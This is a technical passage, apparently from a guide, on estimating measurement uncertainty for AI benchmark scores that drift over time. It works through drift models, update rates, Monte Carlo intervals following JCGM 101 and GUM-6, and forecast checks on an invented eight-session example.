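The variance starts at zero and levels off at τ². With φ = 0, the model reduces to independent session effects. As φ approaches 1, it behaves more like a random walk over the horizons that matter to a tester. The model suits a slow rollout that the provider later reverses, or server conditions that persist for days.

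Correlation also affects the average of past sessions, and GUM-6 shows how much with a thermal bath, a tank of liquid held at a steady temperature. A thermocouple takes 100 readings, one a minute. If the readings were independent, dividing their standard deviation by √100 would give the mean temperature a standard uncertainty of 0.0003 °C. But each reading depends on the previous two, with coefficients of 0.41 and 0.42, and the unpredictable part has a standard deviation of 0.002 °C. For a long series of this kind, the standard uncertainty of the mean is approximately

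0.002 / ((1 − 0.41 − 0.42) × √100) = 0.0012 °C.

GUM-6 reports 0.001 °C, about three times the naive figure. The hundred readings carry roughly as much information as ten independent ones.

The uncertainty can also come out too small when someone runs a short test every day and treats the days as independent. If the deviations on consecutive days have a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further day, the calculated contribution of between-session variation to the uncertainty of a long-run average is too small by a factor of √((1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8)) = 3. Sampling noise doesn't need this adjustment, because the answers in different sessions are still independent draws.

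### Announced updates

When a provider announces an update, the tester knows the date of the step and can start a new series of scores. The old scores describe a system that has been replaced, so averaging them with the new ones would give a value that is wrong for both versions.

Both versions often remain available for a while under separate names, so the tester can link the two series by running both versions on the same items at the same time. The difference δ between their scores estimates the step. If each score has a sampling noise of 1.5 points, δ has a standard uncertainty of 2.1 points. Any judge or server effect that shifts both scores equally cancels in δ.

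Adding δ to the old scores puts the whole history on the new version's scale, but all the shifted scores then share the error in δ. GUM-6 illustrates the danger with ten 1 kΩ resistors connected in series, each calibrated against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 Ω. The total resistance has an uncertainty of 1 Ω because all ten resistors share the same error. Treating the errors as independent would give only 0.32 Ω.

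The average of the six old scores, 73, has a standard uncertainty of 0.9 points. After the shift, the uncertainty is √(0.9² + 2.1²) = 2.3 points. Treating the bridge error as independent for each score would give 1.2 points instead.

The bridge is useful for comparing performance across the update. It also gives the tester a measured jump size, which will help when the next update comes without an announcement. It isn't a substitute for testing the new version, because a session on the new version has sampling noise of only 1.5 points.

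If the old version is no longer available, the only estimate of the step is the difference between its last session and the new version's first, which includes any drift in between. If a tester knows that an alias has moved to a new model but hasn't rerun the test, the old score is nearly useless as an estimate of the new model's score. Judging by the successive open-weight versions described earlier, the change in score could easily have a standard deviation of 10 points.

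### Unannounced updates

An unannounced update is a step change at an unknown time. Sometimes the provider didn't intend the change. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with a modified system prompt because of rogue employees or a bad update.

The drift model needs two parameters: the rate λ, which is the average number of updates per week, and the typical jump size J, in points. If updates occur independently of one another, their number in h weeks follows a Poisson distribution with mean λh. The chance of none at all is e^(−λh). If each jump has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of J, the total change has variance

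u² = λhJ².

Suppose λ = 0.1 per week, J = 3 points and h = 4 weeks. The expected number of updates is 0.4, and the probability of no update is 67%. The variance is 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, so the standard deviation is 1.9 points.

A bell curve with that standard deviation describes the possible score changes poorly. It gives only a 21% chance that the score moves by less than half a point, although there is a 67% chance that it doesn't move at all. It also underestimates the chance of large changes, because the change has a standard deviation of 3.3 points if an update occurs. When the jump sizes follow a bell curve, the usual 95% interval of ±3.7 points contains the true change only 92% of the time. The interval has to be ±4.7 points to contain it 95% of the time.

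The variance λhJ² grows like that of a random walk with q = J√λ, which is 0.95 points in the example. The two models give nearly the same distribution when updates are frequent and small. When updates are rare and large, the standard deviations still match but the distributions are very different, so the tester should sample the jumps by Monte Carlo.

Rare updates can contribute most of the variance while barely changing the interval. Suppose the provider makes minor changes at a rate of 0.1 per week, with J = 1 point, and replaces the whole model at a rate of 0.005 per week (about once in four years), with J = 10. Over four weeks, the minor changes add a variance of 0.4 and the replacements add 2.0. But the chance of a replacement in that time is only 2%, so it may have little effect on a 95% interval. The tester should therefore also state the 2% risk in the text.

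If a daily check has found no change since the last session, the horizon for this term can start on the date of the check. The tester should still keep a small allowance for changes the check can't detect.

Temporary faults need a slightly different treatment because the score recovers. Their effect depends on the chance that the date of use falls within a fault. If a provider has one three-day fault per quarter and each lowers the score by 5 points, that chance is 3.3%. The mean change is −0.2 points and the standard deviation is 0.9 points, regardless of h.

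The table compares the drift models at two horizons. The figures show the contribution of drift alone, except for the line, whose formula also includes the uncertainty of the current level.

| Drift model | Variance at horizon h | u at 4 weeks (points) | u at 26 weeks (points) | When to use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed allowance, a = 5 | a²/3 | 2.9 | 2.9 | Retests at a fixed interval |
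| Line through the six weekly scores | s²(1/n + (t − t̄)²/Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²) | 3.6 | 15.4 | A long record and a known cause |
| Independent session effects, τ = 1.6 | τ² | 1.6 | 1.6 | Conditions that differ each time |
| Cycle of unknown phase, A = 3 | A²/2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | A daily or weekly rhythm |
| Autoregression, τ = 1.6, φ = 0.8 per week | τ²(1 − φ²ʰ) | 1.5 | 1.6 | Effects that fade over weeks |
| Random walk, q = 0.95 | q²h | 1.9 | 4.8 | Many small lasting changes |
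| Unannounced updates, λ = 0.1, J = 3 | λhJ² | 1.9 | 4.8 | Occasional lasting steps |

Most of these drift models give similar uncertainties at four weeks, but they differ by a factor of almost ten at half a year, so the choice of drift model matters more than the exact parameters. A tester can also combine drift models, and session effects and unannounced updates are a sensible pair for many hosted AI models. If the two are independent, their variances add.

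All the formulas express drift in points, which can produce impossible scores near the ends of the scale. A model that scores 97% can't gain 5 points. One solution is to apply the drift to the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert back. A change of 0.15 in the log odds moves a score of 73% by about 3 points but a score of 97% by only about 0.4 points.

### Setting the parameters with few sessions

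Six sessions are too few to determine τ, q, λ and J. The standard deviation of six scores has a relative uncertainty of about 32%, and τ is less certain still because the tester has to subtract the sampling noise. EA states that statistics from fewer than ten observations may be unreliable, and that a well-founded judgement can be as good as a statistical estimate when observations are few.

Earlier models' results on the same test are the best source for estimating the standard deviation. Similarly, in EA's 10 kg example, the laboratory compares the two weights only three times and takes the standard deviation from an earlier, larger set of measurements. A tester with six sessions for each of the current model and three earlier ones can pool the four variances, weighting each by its degrees of freedom. This gives 20 degrees of freedom instead of 5 and halves the relative uncertainty of the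 standard deviation to 16%. Pooling assumes that the models vary by similar amounts, so models from the same provider are preferable.

Published monitoring gives a starting point for λ. The example's λ of 0.1 per week is about 5 updates a year, more than twice the highest rate for any provider in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. With the study's overall rate of 0.86 a year, the chance of no update in four weeks is 94%, and the standard deviation falls from 1.9 to 0.8 points.

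But those rates count changes in outputs, not scores. The tester also has to choose λ and J for the same kind of event, so it would be a mistake to combine the rate of all detectable changes with the 10-point standard deviation seen when one model version replaces another.

Testers can also estimate the update rate from their own monitoring. For quantities estimated from a small count, JCGM 101 gives the expected number of events a gamma distribution with mean k + 1 after k events have been counted. Someone who has watched an endpoint for ten weeks and seen no updates would therefore set the mean of λ to 1 in ten weeks, or 0.1 per week, rather than zero. Letting λ vary over this distribution leaves the variance at 3.6 but raises the chance of no update in four weeks from 67% to 71%, so the tails become a little heavier. The rule assumes no prior information about the rate, and combining it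 with the published figures would lower the result.

J is often the hardest parameter to justify. Its value can draw on bridged updates, published version comparisons and the tester's own judgement. The GUM has a formula for how far to trust such a judgement. A standard uncertainty with relative uncertainty r has about 1/(2r²) degrees of freedom. A value of J that could be wrong by 50% therefore has about 2 degrees of freedom, the same as a standard deviation calculated from three observations, and one that could be wrong by 25% has about 8.

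The result should include the remaining uncertainty in the parameters. GUM-6 gives an example where two methods of measuring the amount of tin in a solution disagree by 0.022 milligrams per gram. A standard calculation estimates the variance between methods and gives the combined value a standard uncertainty of 0.011. A Bayesian calculation, which assigns a probability distribution to that variance, gives 0.025. GUM-6 describes the larger figure as more realistic because two methods provide only one degree of freedom. A tester with two or three sessions has similarly few degrees of freedom and should give τ a distribution instead of a single value.

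Readers must be able to check the tester's judgement, and GUM-6 recommends assessing and documenting how much the conclusions depend on the chosen distributions. This is easy for the jump model. Doubling J to 6 points doubles the standard deviation to 3.8, and halving λ reduces it to 1.3. If either change would alter the decision that depends on the score, the tester needs another session.

### Extrapolation and averaging over models

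Clause 13.2 of GUM-6 warns that it is generally unsafe to use an empirical formula beyond the range of the data it was fitted to, and that polynomials are especially dangerous. In its example from chemistry, a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic all fit five calibration points, but they do worse on two samples outside the range than a formula that chemists derived from theory. No such theory exists for the scores of a hosted model, so every drift model here is empirical.

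Extrapolating from the six weekly scores can be very unreliable. Four weeks after the last session, a constant predicts 73, the fitted line 70 and a fitted quadratic 83. The quadratic fits the six scores most closely, but its prediction is higher than any score the model has achieved. The calculated uncertainty of that prediction is 16 points, which is too large for it to be useful.

Models that start from the current level and let uncertainty grow with time are safer, because they don't project a direction. They still assume that future changes will resemble past ones in size and frequency, but a provider that has made no visible changes for a year could replace its serving software next week. Only running another session resets the forecast horizon to zero.

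The data will rarely identify the right drift model. Even for the thermal bath, with 100 readings, two standard statistical criteria selected different models. Clause 11.10 of GUM-6 suggests averaging the results of several models and including uncertainty about the choice of model in the total uncertainty. In its simplest example, four ways of estimating the copper content of flour give 3.39, 3.21, 3.23 and 3.22 micrograms per gram. Weighting each by the reciprocal of its squared uncertainty gives an average of 3.25, with a standard uncertainty of 0.17.

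That weighting would be a mistake for drift. A model that allows for no change at all gives the average of the six scores a standard uncertainty of only 0.6 points. In an average with the three models below, it would receive more than four-fifths of the weight simply because it ignores drift. It is better to assign each model a probability wₖ based on how plausible it is. If model k predicts yₖ with standard uncertainty uₖ, the average is ȳ = Σwₖyₖ, and its variance is

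u² = Σwₖuₖ² + Σwₖ(yₖ − ȳ)².

The second sum is the disagreement between the models.

For the six scores at a horizon of four weeks, a tester might choose these probabilities:

| Drift model | Probability | Prediction | u (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent session effects | 0.5 | 73.0 | 1.8 |
| Unannounced updates, starting from the last session | 0.3 | 74.0 | 2.4 |
| Straight line | 0.2 | 70.0 | 3.6 |

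The average is 72.7 with a standard uncertainty of 2.8 points, and disagreement between the models accounts for about a quarter of the variance. The models' probabilities are a judgement, but using a single model means giving it a probability of 1, which is much harder to defend with data from six sessions.

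## Running the Monte Carlo calculation, with a worked example

The Monte Carlo calculation turns a drift model into a distribution for the expected score at a later date. It takes a few seconds on an ordinary computer.

In this invented example, a tester runs the same 500 questions once a week, in weeks 0 to 7, and asks each question twice per session. The scores, in percent, are 81.0, 80.2, 80.6, 78.4, 79.0, 77.6, 77.8 and 77.4. In a typical session, 36 of the questions get one right and one wrong answer, so the sampling noise is √36/(2 × 500) = 0.006, or 0.6 points. The tester has ruled out changes in the judge and the test software, and wants to estimate the expected score in week 11, four weeks after the last session.

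Something clearly changed during those eight weeks. The scores have a variance of 2.05, compared with 0.36 from sampling noise, and noise alone would produce a ratio this large about once in 700,000 series. The kind of change is much less clear.

### The algorithm

JCGM 101 sets out the Monte Carlo method in six steps in clause 5.9 and gives the details in clause 7. For a drifting score, it helps to split the drawing of inputs in two:

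1. Choose the number of Monte Carlo trials, M. One million is a good default.
2. Draw the parameters of the drift model, such as the current level, the slope or the update rate. Draw them jointly, and only once in each trial.
3. Draw the events between the last session and the target date, such as the weekly steps of a random walk or the number and sizes of updates.
4. Put these values into the formula to get the expected score at the target date.
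5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are M results.
6. Sort the results from lowest to highest.
7. Take their mean as the estimate and their standard deviation as u. With a million trials, the 25,000th and 975,000th sorted values are the ends of the 95% interval.

Fitting the random walk to the eight scores gives an expected score of 77.6 in week 7, with a standard uncertainty of 0.49. The standard deviation of one week's change, q, is 0.67 points. Each trial draws an expected score for week 7 and four weekly steps, then adds them up. The results have a mean of 77.6 and a standard deviation of 1.4, and 95% of them lie between 74.8 and 80.4.

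Step 4 leaves out the sampling noise of any future session, because the measurand is the expected score. To predict the observed score of a session in week 11, a tester has to add one more draw, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

The interval in step 7 leaves 2.5% of the results on each side. JCGM 101 also allows the shortest interval, which the tester finds by sliding a window of 950,000 values along the sorted list and keeping the position where the first and last values are closest together. The two intervals are the same for a symmetric distribution, apart from random error.

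### What to draw once and what to draw afresh

The most likely programming mistake is to redraw a quantity that should stay fixed within a trial. Each trial represents one possible history of the hosted model. If that history includes a steady decline, the program must draw the slope once and use it for every week.

In the example, a straight line fitted to the scores falls by 0.54 points a week, with a standard uncertainty of 0.093. If the program draws the slope once per run, the change over four weeks has a standard uncertainty of 4 × 0.093 = 0.37 points. Drawing a new slope every week wrongly reduces this to 0.19, because the errors partly cancel. The weekly steps of a random walk are independent, so drawing each one separately gives the correct uncertainty of 1.3 points. Drawing one step and multiplying it by four would give 2.7.

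The same mistake with a shared quantity is possible in GUM-6's example of ten resistors, all calibrated against one standard. A correct program draws one value of the standard per trial, multiplies it by each of the ten measured ratios and adds the results, which gives the total a standard uncertainty of 1 Ω. Drawing a separate value of the standard for each resistor incorrectly gives 0.32 Ω.

For test scores, the shared quantity is often a correction for a new judge. Suppose the tester had applied the same correction to all eight scores, with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 points. That uncertainty should add 0.5 points to the uncertainty of the average, but drawing the correction separately for each score would add only 0.18. Separate draws can also overstate the uncertainty. A shared correction cancels in the difference between two sessions, but separate draws would wrongly add 0.71 points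 of uncertainty.

Parameters from the same fit also need to be drawn jointly. In week 0 the fitted line is at 80.9, with a standard uncertainty of 0.39. If the true line starts higher, it must also fall faster to pass through the later scores, so the errors in the starting level and the slope have a correlation of −0.84. Drawing the two independently widens the interval for the line's prediction in week 11 from ±1.4 points to ±2.1.

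JCGM 101 gives a recipe for drawing correlated bell-curve inputs from independent ones. With two independent draws z₁ and z₂ from a standard bell curve, the recipe here is

level in week 0 = 80.9 + 0.387 z₁

slope = −0.543 + 0.0926 (−0.837 z₁ + 0.548 z₂).

It also points out that rewriting the formula can sometimes remove the correlation, and that is the easier option here. The level at week 3.5, the middle of the series, is 79.0, and its error is independent of the slope's, so the program can draw the two separately and calculate level + slope × 7.5.

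### How many trials

For a 95% interval, JCGM 101 recommends at least 200,000 trials and says that a million will often give the interval's length correct to one or two significant digits. The error in each end of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of M, the number of trials. In the random-walk example, that error would typically be 0.04 points with 10,000 trials and 0.004 points with a million.

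The tester can also use an adaptive procedure, which stops when the results have settled. The program runs batches of 10,000 trials and calculates the mean, u and both ends of the interval for each batch. It then averages each of these four numbers over the batches so far and estimates the standard deviation of that average. It stops when twice this standard deviation is within the tolerance for all four numbers. The tolerance is half a unit in the last digit of u that the tester wants to report, so it is 0.05 if u is reported as 1.4.

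The procedure can stop too early because two or three batches can agree by luck. Pantić, Burger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of Adaptive Monte Carlo Procedures Using Differential Pressure Measurement Model*, ran it 10,000 times on a calculation about two pressure balances. The ends of the interval should have been within tolerance in at least 95% of runs, but they were in slightly below 90%. About 7% of runs stopped after the second batch, and most of those were out of tolerance. Replacing the factor of 2 with the matching value from the t-distribution, which is 12.7 for two batches, raised the share of runs within tolerance to about 97%.

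Wubbeler, Harris and colleagues (2010) showed that simple adaptive schemes can miss their stated accuracy. In *A two-stage procedure for determining the number of trials*, they propose instead running a first set of batches and using its scatter to decide how many more batches are needed. Adaptive methods are worthwhile when the formula is slow to evaluate. Drift formulas are quick to evaluate, so a tester can run a million trials, repeat the run with different random numbers and check that the digits to be reported stay the same.

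More trials make the computed interval more precise, but they add no information about the hosted model. A billion trials of the random walk would give the interval to four decimal places, but they would not correct it if the hosted model had not followed a random walk.

### Few sessions and uncertain variances

Crowder and Moyer criticised the proposed version of JCGM 101 for assuming that the input distributions are known exactly. In practice, people often estimate them from small samples, and treating the estimates as exact leaves out part of the uncertainty. Crowder and Moyer proposed a two-stage Monte Carlo procedure to account for this.

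In the most common case, a tester knows the mean and variance only from n scores that scatter independently. JCGM 101 then assigns the mean a t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution. A program can sample from this t-distribution in two draws. It first draws a variance V by dividing the sum of the scores' squared deviations from their mean by a random value from the chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It then draws the mean from a normal distribution with variance V/n.

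The standard uncertainty of the mean then becomes √((n − 1)/(n − 3)) × s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the scores. This is 18% larger than the usual s/√n for eight sessions and 73% larger for four. For three sessions or fewer, the distribution has such heavy tails that its standard deviation is infinite. The program will still print a value for u, but that value will keep changing as M grows. The 95% interval remains valid, so a tester with three sessions should report the interval and leave out u.

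In the eight-session example, this matters most for the model with independent session effects. The sum of squared deviations is 14.32. In each trial, the program divides 14.32 by a chi-square draw to get V, then subtracts the sampling variance of 0.36 to get τ², which it sets to zero if the result is negative. It draws the long-run mean with variance V/8 and adds a new session effect with variance τ². The resulting interval is 79.0 ± 3.4. Multiplying u = 1.39 by 2.36 from the t-distribution gives a quick approximation of ±3.3. Treating τ as known and multiplying by 1.96 would give only ±2.7.

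The random walk's q is even less certain. The differences between successive scores give q² = 0.45, or q ≈ 0.67, but the estimate of q² has a standard uncertainty of about 0.7. Suppose the tester considers 0.67, half that value and double that value equally likely for q. For each trial, the tester then draws one of the three at random and uses it throughout. The interval widens from ±2.8 to about ±4.0 points, mainly because the largest q produces nearly all the extreme results.

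The same approach works for a parameter that comes from judgement. A tester who thinks the typical jump size J is between 2 and 6 points can give J a distribution over that range and draw from it. According to JCGM 101, the Monte Carlo method doesn't need the degrees of freedom that the GUM attaches to such a parameter.

### Five drift models for the same eight scores

The table shows the answers for week 11 when the tester assumes one drift model is correct. These figures don't require a simulation, so readers can check them with a calculator.

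| Drift model | Estimate | u | 95% interval | Calculation of u |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No drift | 79.0 | 0.21 | ±0.4 (78.6–79.4) | 0.6/√8 |
| Independent session effects | 79.0 | 1.39 | ±3.3 (75.7–82.3) | √(1.69 + 2.05/8), with the t-value 2.36 |
| Straight line | 74.9 | 0.73 | ±1.4 (73.5–76.4) | 0.6 × √(1/8 + 7.5²/42) |
| Random walk, q = 0.67 | 77.6 | 1.42 | ±2.8 (74.8–80.4) | √(0.49² + 4 × 0.67²) |
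| One step after week 2 | 78.0 | 0.27 | ±0.5 (77.5–78.6) | 0.6/√5 |

Assuming no drift gives the narrowest interval, but the scores have already ruled out that assumption. A tester gets this interval by pooling all eight sessions and using only the sampling noise.

Independent session effects explain how much the scores vary but not the order they come in. Half the mean squared difference between consecutive scores is 0.58, far below the overall variance of 2.05, so the changes seem to persist from week to week.

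The straight line and the single step both fit well. A common measure of fit is chi-square, the sum of the squared distances between the scores and the fitted values, divided by the sampling variance. With eight scores and two fitted parameters (a level and a slope, or a level before the step and one after it), chi-square should be around 6. It is 5.4 for the line and 5.6 for the step, so fit is no reason to prefer either.

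Yet their intervals for the expected score in week 11 don't overlap, because the line's ends at 76.4 and the step's starts at 77.5. Under GUM-6, results from alternative models of the same measurement should agree within their stated uncertainties. When they don't, at least one interval is too narrow, and a good fit to past scores can't show which. Another session in week 11 probably would, because the two predictions for that week differ by 3.1 points, about five times the sampling noise.

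Moving the step by one or two sessions raises chi-square to at least 13.6. If every date was equally plausible beforehand, the scores give a probability of about 97% that the step came between weeks 2 and 3, so its date is not the problem.

The main weakness of the ±0.5 is its assumption that the model won't be updated again. The model changed once in seven weeks, and if updates continue at that average rate, the chance of none in the next four weeks, up to week 11, is only 56%. Allowing for these updates, with jumps of typical size J = 2.5 points (close to the observed step of 2.6), widens the interval to 78.0 ± 4.5. This is nine times as wide as the interval in the table, although both calculations use the same eight scores and the same step.

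### A distribution with two peaks

A tester who can't choose between the line and the step can use both. In each Monte Carlo trial, the program picks one of the two at random, with probabilities that reflect how plausible the tester finds them, and calculates the score for week 11 from that one. The pseudocode gives them equal weight:

```
M = 1000000
rate = 0      # average number of further updates per week
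J = 2.5       # typical size of a further update, in points

for r = 1 to M:
    if uniform(0, 1) < 0.5:
        # straight line, measured from week 3.5
        level = normal(79.0, 0.212)
        slope = normal(-0.543, 0.0926)
        y[r] = level + slope * (11 - 3.5)
    else:
        # one step after week 2, then any further updates
        n = poisson(4 * rate)
        y[r] = normal(78.04, 0.268) + J * sqrt(n) * normal(0, 1)

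sort y
print mean(y), standard_deviation(y)
print y[25000], y[975000]
```

Here normal(a, b) is a random draw from a bell curve with mean a and standard deviation b, and each call makes a new draw. The sum of n independent jumps has a standard deviation of J√n, so one draw is enough to simulate their total.

With no further updates, the results form two separate peaks, a broad one around 74.9 and a narrow one around 78.0. The 95% interval runs from 73.7 to 78.5. The mean, 76.5, is a poor single estimate because fewer than 4% of the results lie within half a point of it. The standard deviation is 1.65, so the usual ±1.96u interval would run from 73.3 to 79.7, and its upper end would be more than a point too high.

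Clause 5.10 of JCGM 101 lists conditions under which the Monte Carlo method is valid. One is that the distribution of the result has a single peak, but according to a note, this condition applies only to the shortest interval. With several peaks, two different intervals can tie for the shortest. The interval that leaves 2.5% on each side doesn't have this problem, so the condition doesn't rule out using it for the mixture.

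The other conditions matter more for drift:

- The formula must be continuous near the best estimates of its inputs. A switch between two formulas isn't continuous, but the tester can treat the expected score in week 11 as a single input with a two-peaked distribution, which satisfies the condition.
- The distribution must have no spikes at single values and no gaps. A 56% chance of no further update would put a spike at zero change, but adding the uncertainty of the current level spreads it out.
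- The mean and variance must exist if the tester wants to report them, which rules out u for three sessions or fewer.
- M must be large enough.

A near-gap between the peaks can cause trouble even when the conditions hold. The table shows how the interval depends on the weight that the tester gives to the line:

| Weight on the line | 95% interval |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 73.7–78.5 |
| 20% | 74.1–78.5 |
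| 3% | 75.6–78.6 |
| 2% | 77.4–78.6 |

The weight makes little difference between 50% and 20%, so the tester needn't choose it precisely. But lowering it from 3% to 2% moves the lower end of the interval by almost two points, because the whole lower peak then fits into the 2.5% that the interval leaves out at that end. Similarly, if a rare event such as the replacement of the whole model has a probability close to 2.5%, a tiny change in its assumed rate can add it to the interval or remove it.

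When the results form two well-separated peaks, two ranges describe them better than one interval. With equal weights, 73.6–76.2 and 77.4–78.6 together contain 95% of the results. They cover 3.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the single interval, and leave out the scores near 77 that the tester considers unlikely.

That claim assumes no further updates. Setting the rate in the pseudocode to 1/7 per week fills the valley and widens the interval to about 73.5–81.4. The random walk with its three possible values of q gave almost the same result, 73.5–81.5. The agreement is partly luck, but it suggests that a realistic interval for this series is about eight points wide, ten times the 0.8-point interval from sampling noise alone.

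### Scores near 0% or 100%

Suppose a model scores 97% and the tester expects drift with a standard uncertainty of 2 points by the date of use. About 7% of the trials will produce a score above 100%. Setting those scores to 100% is not a good solution, because it implies that one history in fifteen ends with a perfect score.

It is better to apply the drift to the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), as before. A score of 97% has log odds of 3.48. To convert a small uncertainty in the score to this scale, the tester divides it by p(1 − p), so 0.02 becomes 0.02/(0.97 × 0.03) = 0.69. Each trial draws a value x from a bell curve with mean 3.48 and standard deviation 0.69, then converts it back to a score with p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The resulting 95% interval is 89.4–99.2%, which extends much further below the current score than above it.

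The mean of the results is 96.3%, not 97%, even though the drift on the log-odds scale is as likely to be positive as negative. This is because a fall in the log odds lowers the result by more percentage points than an equal rise adds. JCGM 101 warns that if the formula isn't linear, the average of the results generally differs from the formula's value at the best estimates. The median is still 97%, so the tester should state which of the two they report.

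Converting a drift estimate from points to log odds is only approximate for changes this large. If the tester has earlier scores for the model, it is better to convert each score to log odds and estimate the drift on that scale. For the eight-session series, which stays well away from 100%, using log odds moves the ends of the random-walk interval by only about 0.1 points.

### When the closed formula is enough

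The closed formula is enough when a tester uses one drift model with fixed parameters, as in each row of the table of five models. This formula is the law of propagation of uncertainty, with an interval of 1.96u or with the corresponding t-value in place of 1.96.

Monte Carlo is necessary when the drift model includes any of the following:

- *Jumps.* With possible further updates after the step, the closed formula gives ±3.7 points instead of ±4.5, and contains the true score only 92% of the time.
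- *Mixtures of drift models.* The closed formula can't represent two peaks.
- *Bounds.* These include scores near 0% or 100%, and fixed allowances that make up most of the uncertainty.
- *Uncertain variances.* With three possible values of q, averaging their variances gives ±3.6 points, compared with ±4.0 from the simulation.

The interval from the closed formula can also be too wide. In one example in JCGM 101, the result is the sum of four inputs with rectangular distributions, one of them ten times wider than the rest. The closed formula gives ±19.9 and Monte Carlo gives ±17.0. The same happens with a fixed drift allowance of ±5 points combined with sampling noise of 0.6, where the closed formula gives ±5.8 and Monte Carlo gives ±5.0.

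A formula that isn't a sum can produce a more serious error, as in a chemistry example from GUM-6. Bromine has two stable isotopes, and if a fraction x of the atoms are the lighter one, the fraction of two-atom molecules that contain one of each is 2x(1 − x). This curve is flat at x = 0.5, so the sensitivity coefficient is zero and the law of propagation gives an uncertainty of zero, however uncertain x is. Monte Carlo gives a small but nonzero value.

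The same formula comes up in tests of consistency. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that exactly one of two answers is correct is 2p(1 − p). For a question with p = 0.5 ± 0.1, the closed formula would give this disagreement rate an uncertainty of zero.

The GUM's standard remedy is to add higher-order terms, but that guidance is being revised. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee found a significant inconsistency in how the GUM treats such formulas and began the final circulation of an amendment in December 2025. The draft of GUM-7, a successor to JCGM 101, was also well advanced by January 2026.

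A tester unsure whether the closed formula is good enough can run both it and the simulation once. JCGM 101 recommends comparing the lower ends of the two intervals and the upper ends, and accepting the formula if both pairs agree within the tolerance used for the adaptive procedure. For the random walk with a fixed q they agree, so the tester could update that interval every week in a spreadsheet. With an uncertain q, the lower ends differ by about 0.5 points and the tolerance is 0.05, so the tester should keep the simulation.

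## Checking that the intervals hold, and reporting them

A Monte Carlo interval reflects the tester's assumptions, but the calculation can't show that one of them is wrong, as the conflicting intervals from the straight-line and single-step drift models showed. To find out whether a drift model works, the tester has to compare its predictions with new scores.

GUM-6, which OIML reprints, describes experimental evidence of performance as the most general check of a measurement model (clause 12). A laboratory can measure a certified reference material, whose value it knows, or compare its results with those of other laboratories. Nobody can certify a hosted model's score for a given date, so the best substitute is usually the next evaluation session. GUM-6 also calls for confirmation that the predicted uncertainties match the observed performance, so a check should test the interval's width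 as well as its centre.

GUM-6 also suggests generating artificial data from a known value and checking whether the calculation recovers it. A tester can simulate thousands of series from the chosen drift model, calculate a 95% interval for each, and count how many contain the simulated true value. If the share is far from 95%, the program probably has a bug, such as redrawing the slope every week. A share near 95% shows only that the program matches the drift model, not that the hosted model does.

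### The forecast check

The tester can check a drift model against real scores as follows:

1. Fit the drift model to the early sessions only.
2. Forecast the expected score at a later session, with its standard uncertainty u.
3. Add the sampling noise of that session, σₑ, to get the standard deviation of the forecast error, √(u² + σₑ²).
4. Subtract the forecast from the actual score and divide by this standard deviation. With a bell-curve distribution, a result beyond ±1.96 is a miss for a 95% interval.
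5. Repeat for other sessions and count the misses.

If the forecast comes from a simulation, the tester adds this noise within each trial, as before, and uses the simulated 95% interval.

Step 3 is easy to forget. Suppose a hosted model hasn't changed, and the tester averages five sessions, each with a sampling noise of 0.6 points. The 95% interval for the expected score is ±0.5 points, but the next session's score would fall outside it 42% of the time, even though the drift model is correct.

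In the eight-session series, the tester could have fitted each drift model to weeks 0–4 and forecast the score for week 7, which turned out to be 77.4:

| Drift model | Forecast for week 7 | Standard deviation of the error | Error in standard deviations | Inside the 95% interval? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No drift | 79.8 | 0.66 | −3.7 | No |
| Independent session effects | 79.8 | 1.20 | −2.0 | Yes |
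| Straight line | 76.9 | 1.15 | +0.4 | Yes |
| Random walk | 79.0 | 1.72 | −0.9 | Yes |
| One step after week 2 | 78.7 | 0.73 | −1.8 | Yes |

(The model with independent session effects passes at −2.0 because its variance comes from only five scores. The t-distribution then sets the limit at 2.78 instead of 1.96.)

All the parameters also have to come from weeks 0–4. The random walk's weekly step q is 0.88 points when estimated from those five sessions and 0.67 when estimated from all eight. Using 0.67 would base the forecast partly on the result it is meant to predict. The check is also more convincing if the tester writes the forecast down before running the session, because it is easy to find a drift model that would have predicted a score that is already known.

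One forecast was enough to reject the assumption of no drift, but the other four models all passed. Forecasting one week ahead and refitting after each session gives more evidence from the same data. For weeks 3 to 7, the straight line never misses, while the no-drift average misses four times out of five, which would happen by chance about once in 33,000 series.

Counting misses ignores their size, so the tester should also divide each error by the forecast's standard deviation, square the results, and add them up. If the intervals have the right width, the total for five forecasts should be about 5. The straight line gives 4.7 and the no-drift average gives 38.9. A total far below the number of forecasts would suggest that the intervals are too wide.

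### How little a short series can show

Five forecasts without a miss are weak evidence that the intervals hold. Intervals that contain the score only 80% of the time have about a one-in-three chance of producing no misses in five forecasts, and intervals that contain it only 55% of the time still have a 5% chance.

With 20 independent forecasts and 95% intervals, the tester should expect one miss. If the true coverage is 95%, the probability of four or more misses is only 1.6%, so four or more would be good evidence that the intervals are too narrow. But this check often fails to detect intervals that are too narrow. The probability of four or more misses is 59% if the true coverage is 80%, and only 13% if it is 90%.

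Collecting twenty independent four-week forecasts takes 80 weeks, because the forecasts can't overlap. If a tester makes a new forecast every week, a single unannounced update can cause four of them to miss. Pooling results from several hosted models would be faster, but models from one provider may share an update to the serving software, so their forecasts can miss at the same time.

The forecasts also test the intervals only under the conditions present during the sessions. Tschisgale and Wulff warn that data from a narrow window of time may misrepresent a model's long-run performance. Their own evidence for daily and weekly cycles is weak, but coverage measured in a narrow window may likewise misrepresent long-run coverage.

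Past coverage doesn't show whether the intervals will hold after a new kind of update. Suppose a tester forecasts a model's score every week for a year and the intervals contain it about 95% of the time. If the provider never replaced the whole model during that year, the tester still doesn't know whether the intervals would hold through a replacement. A year without a replacement is statistically compatible with a rate of up to three a year, and at that rate the chance of one in the next four weeks is 21%. Narrowing that range requires other information, such as knowledge of the provider's release habits.

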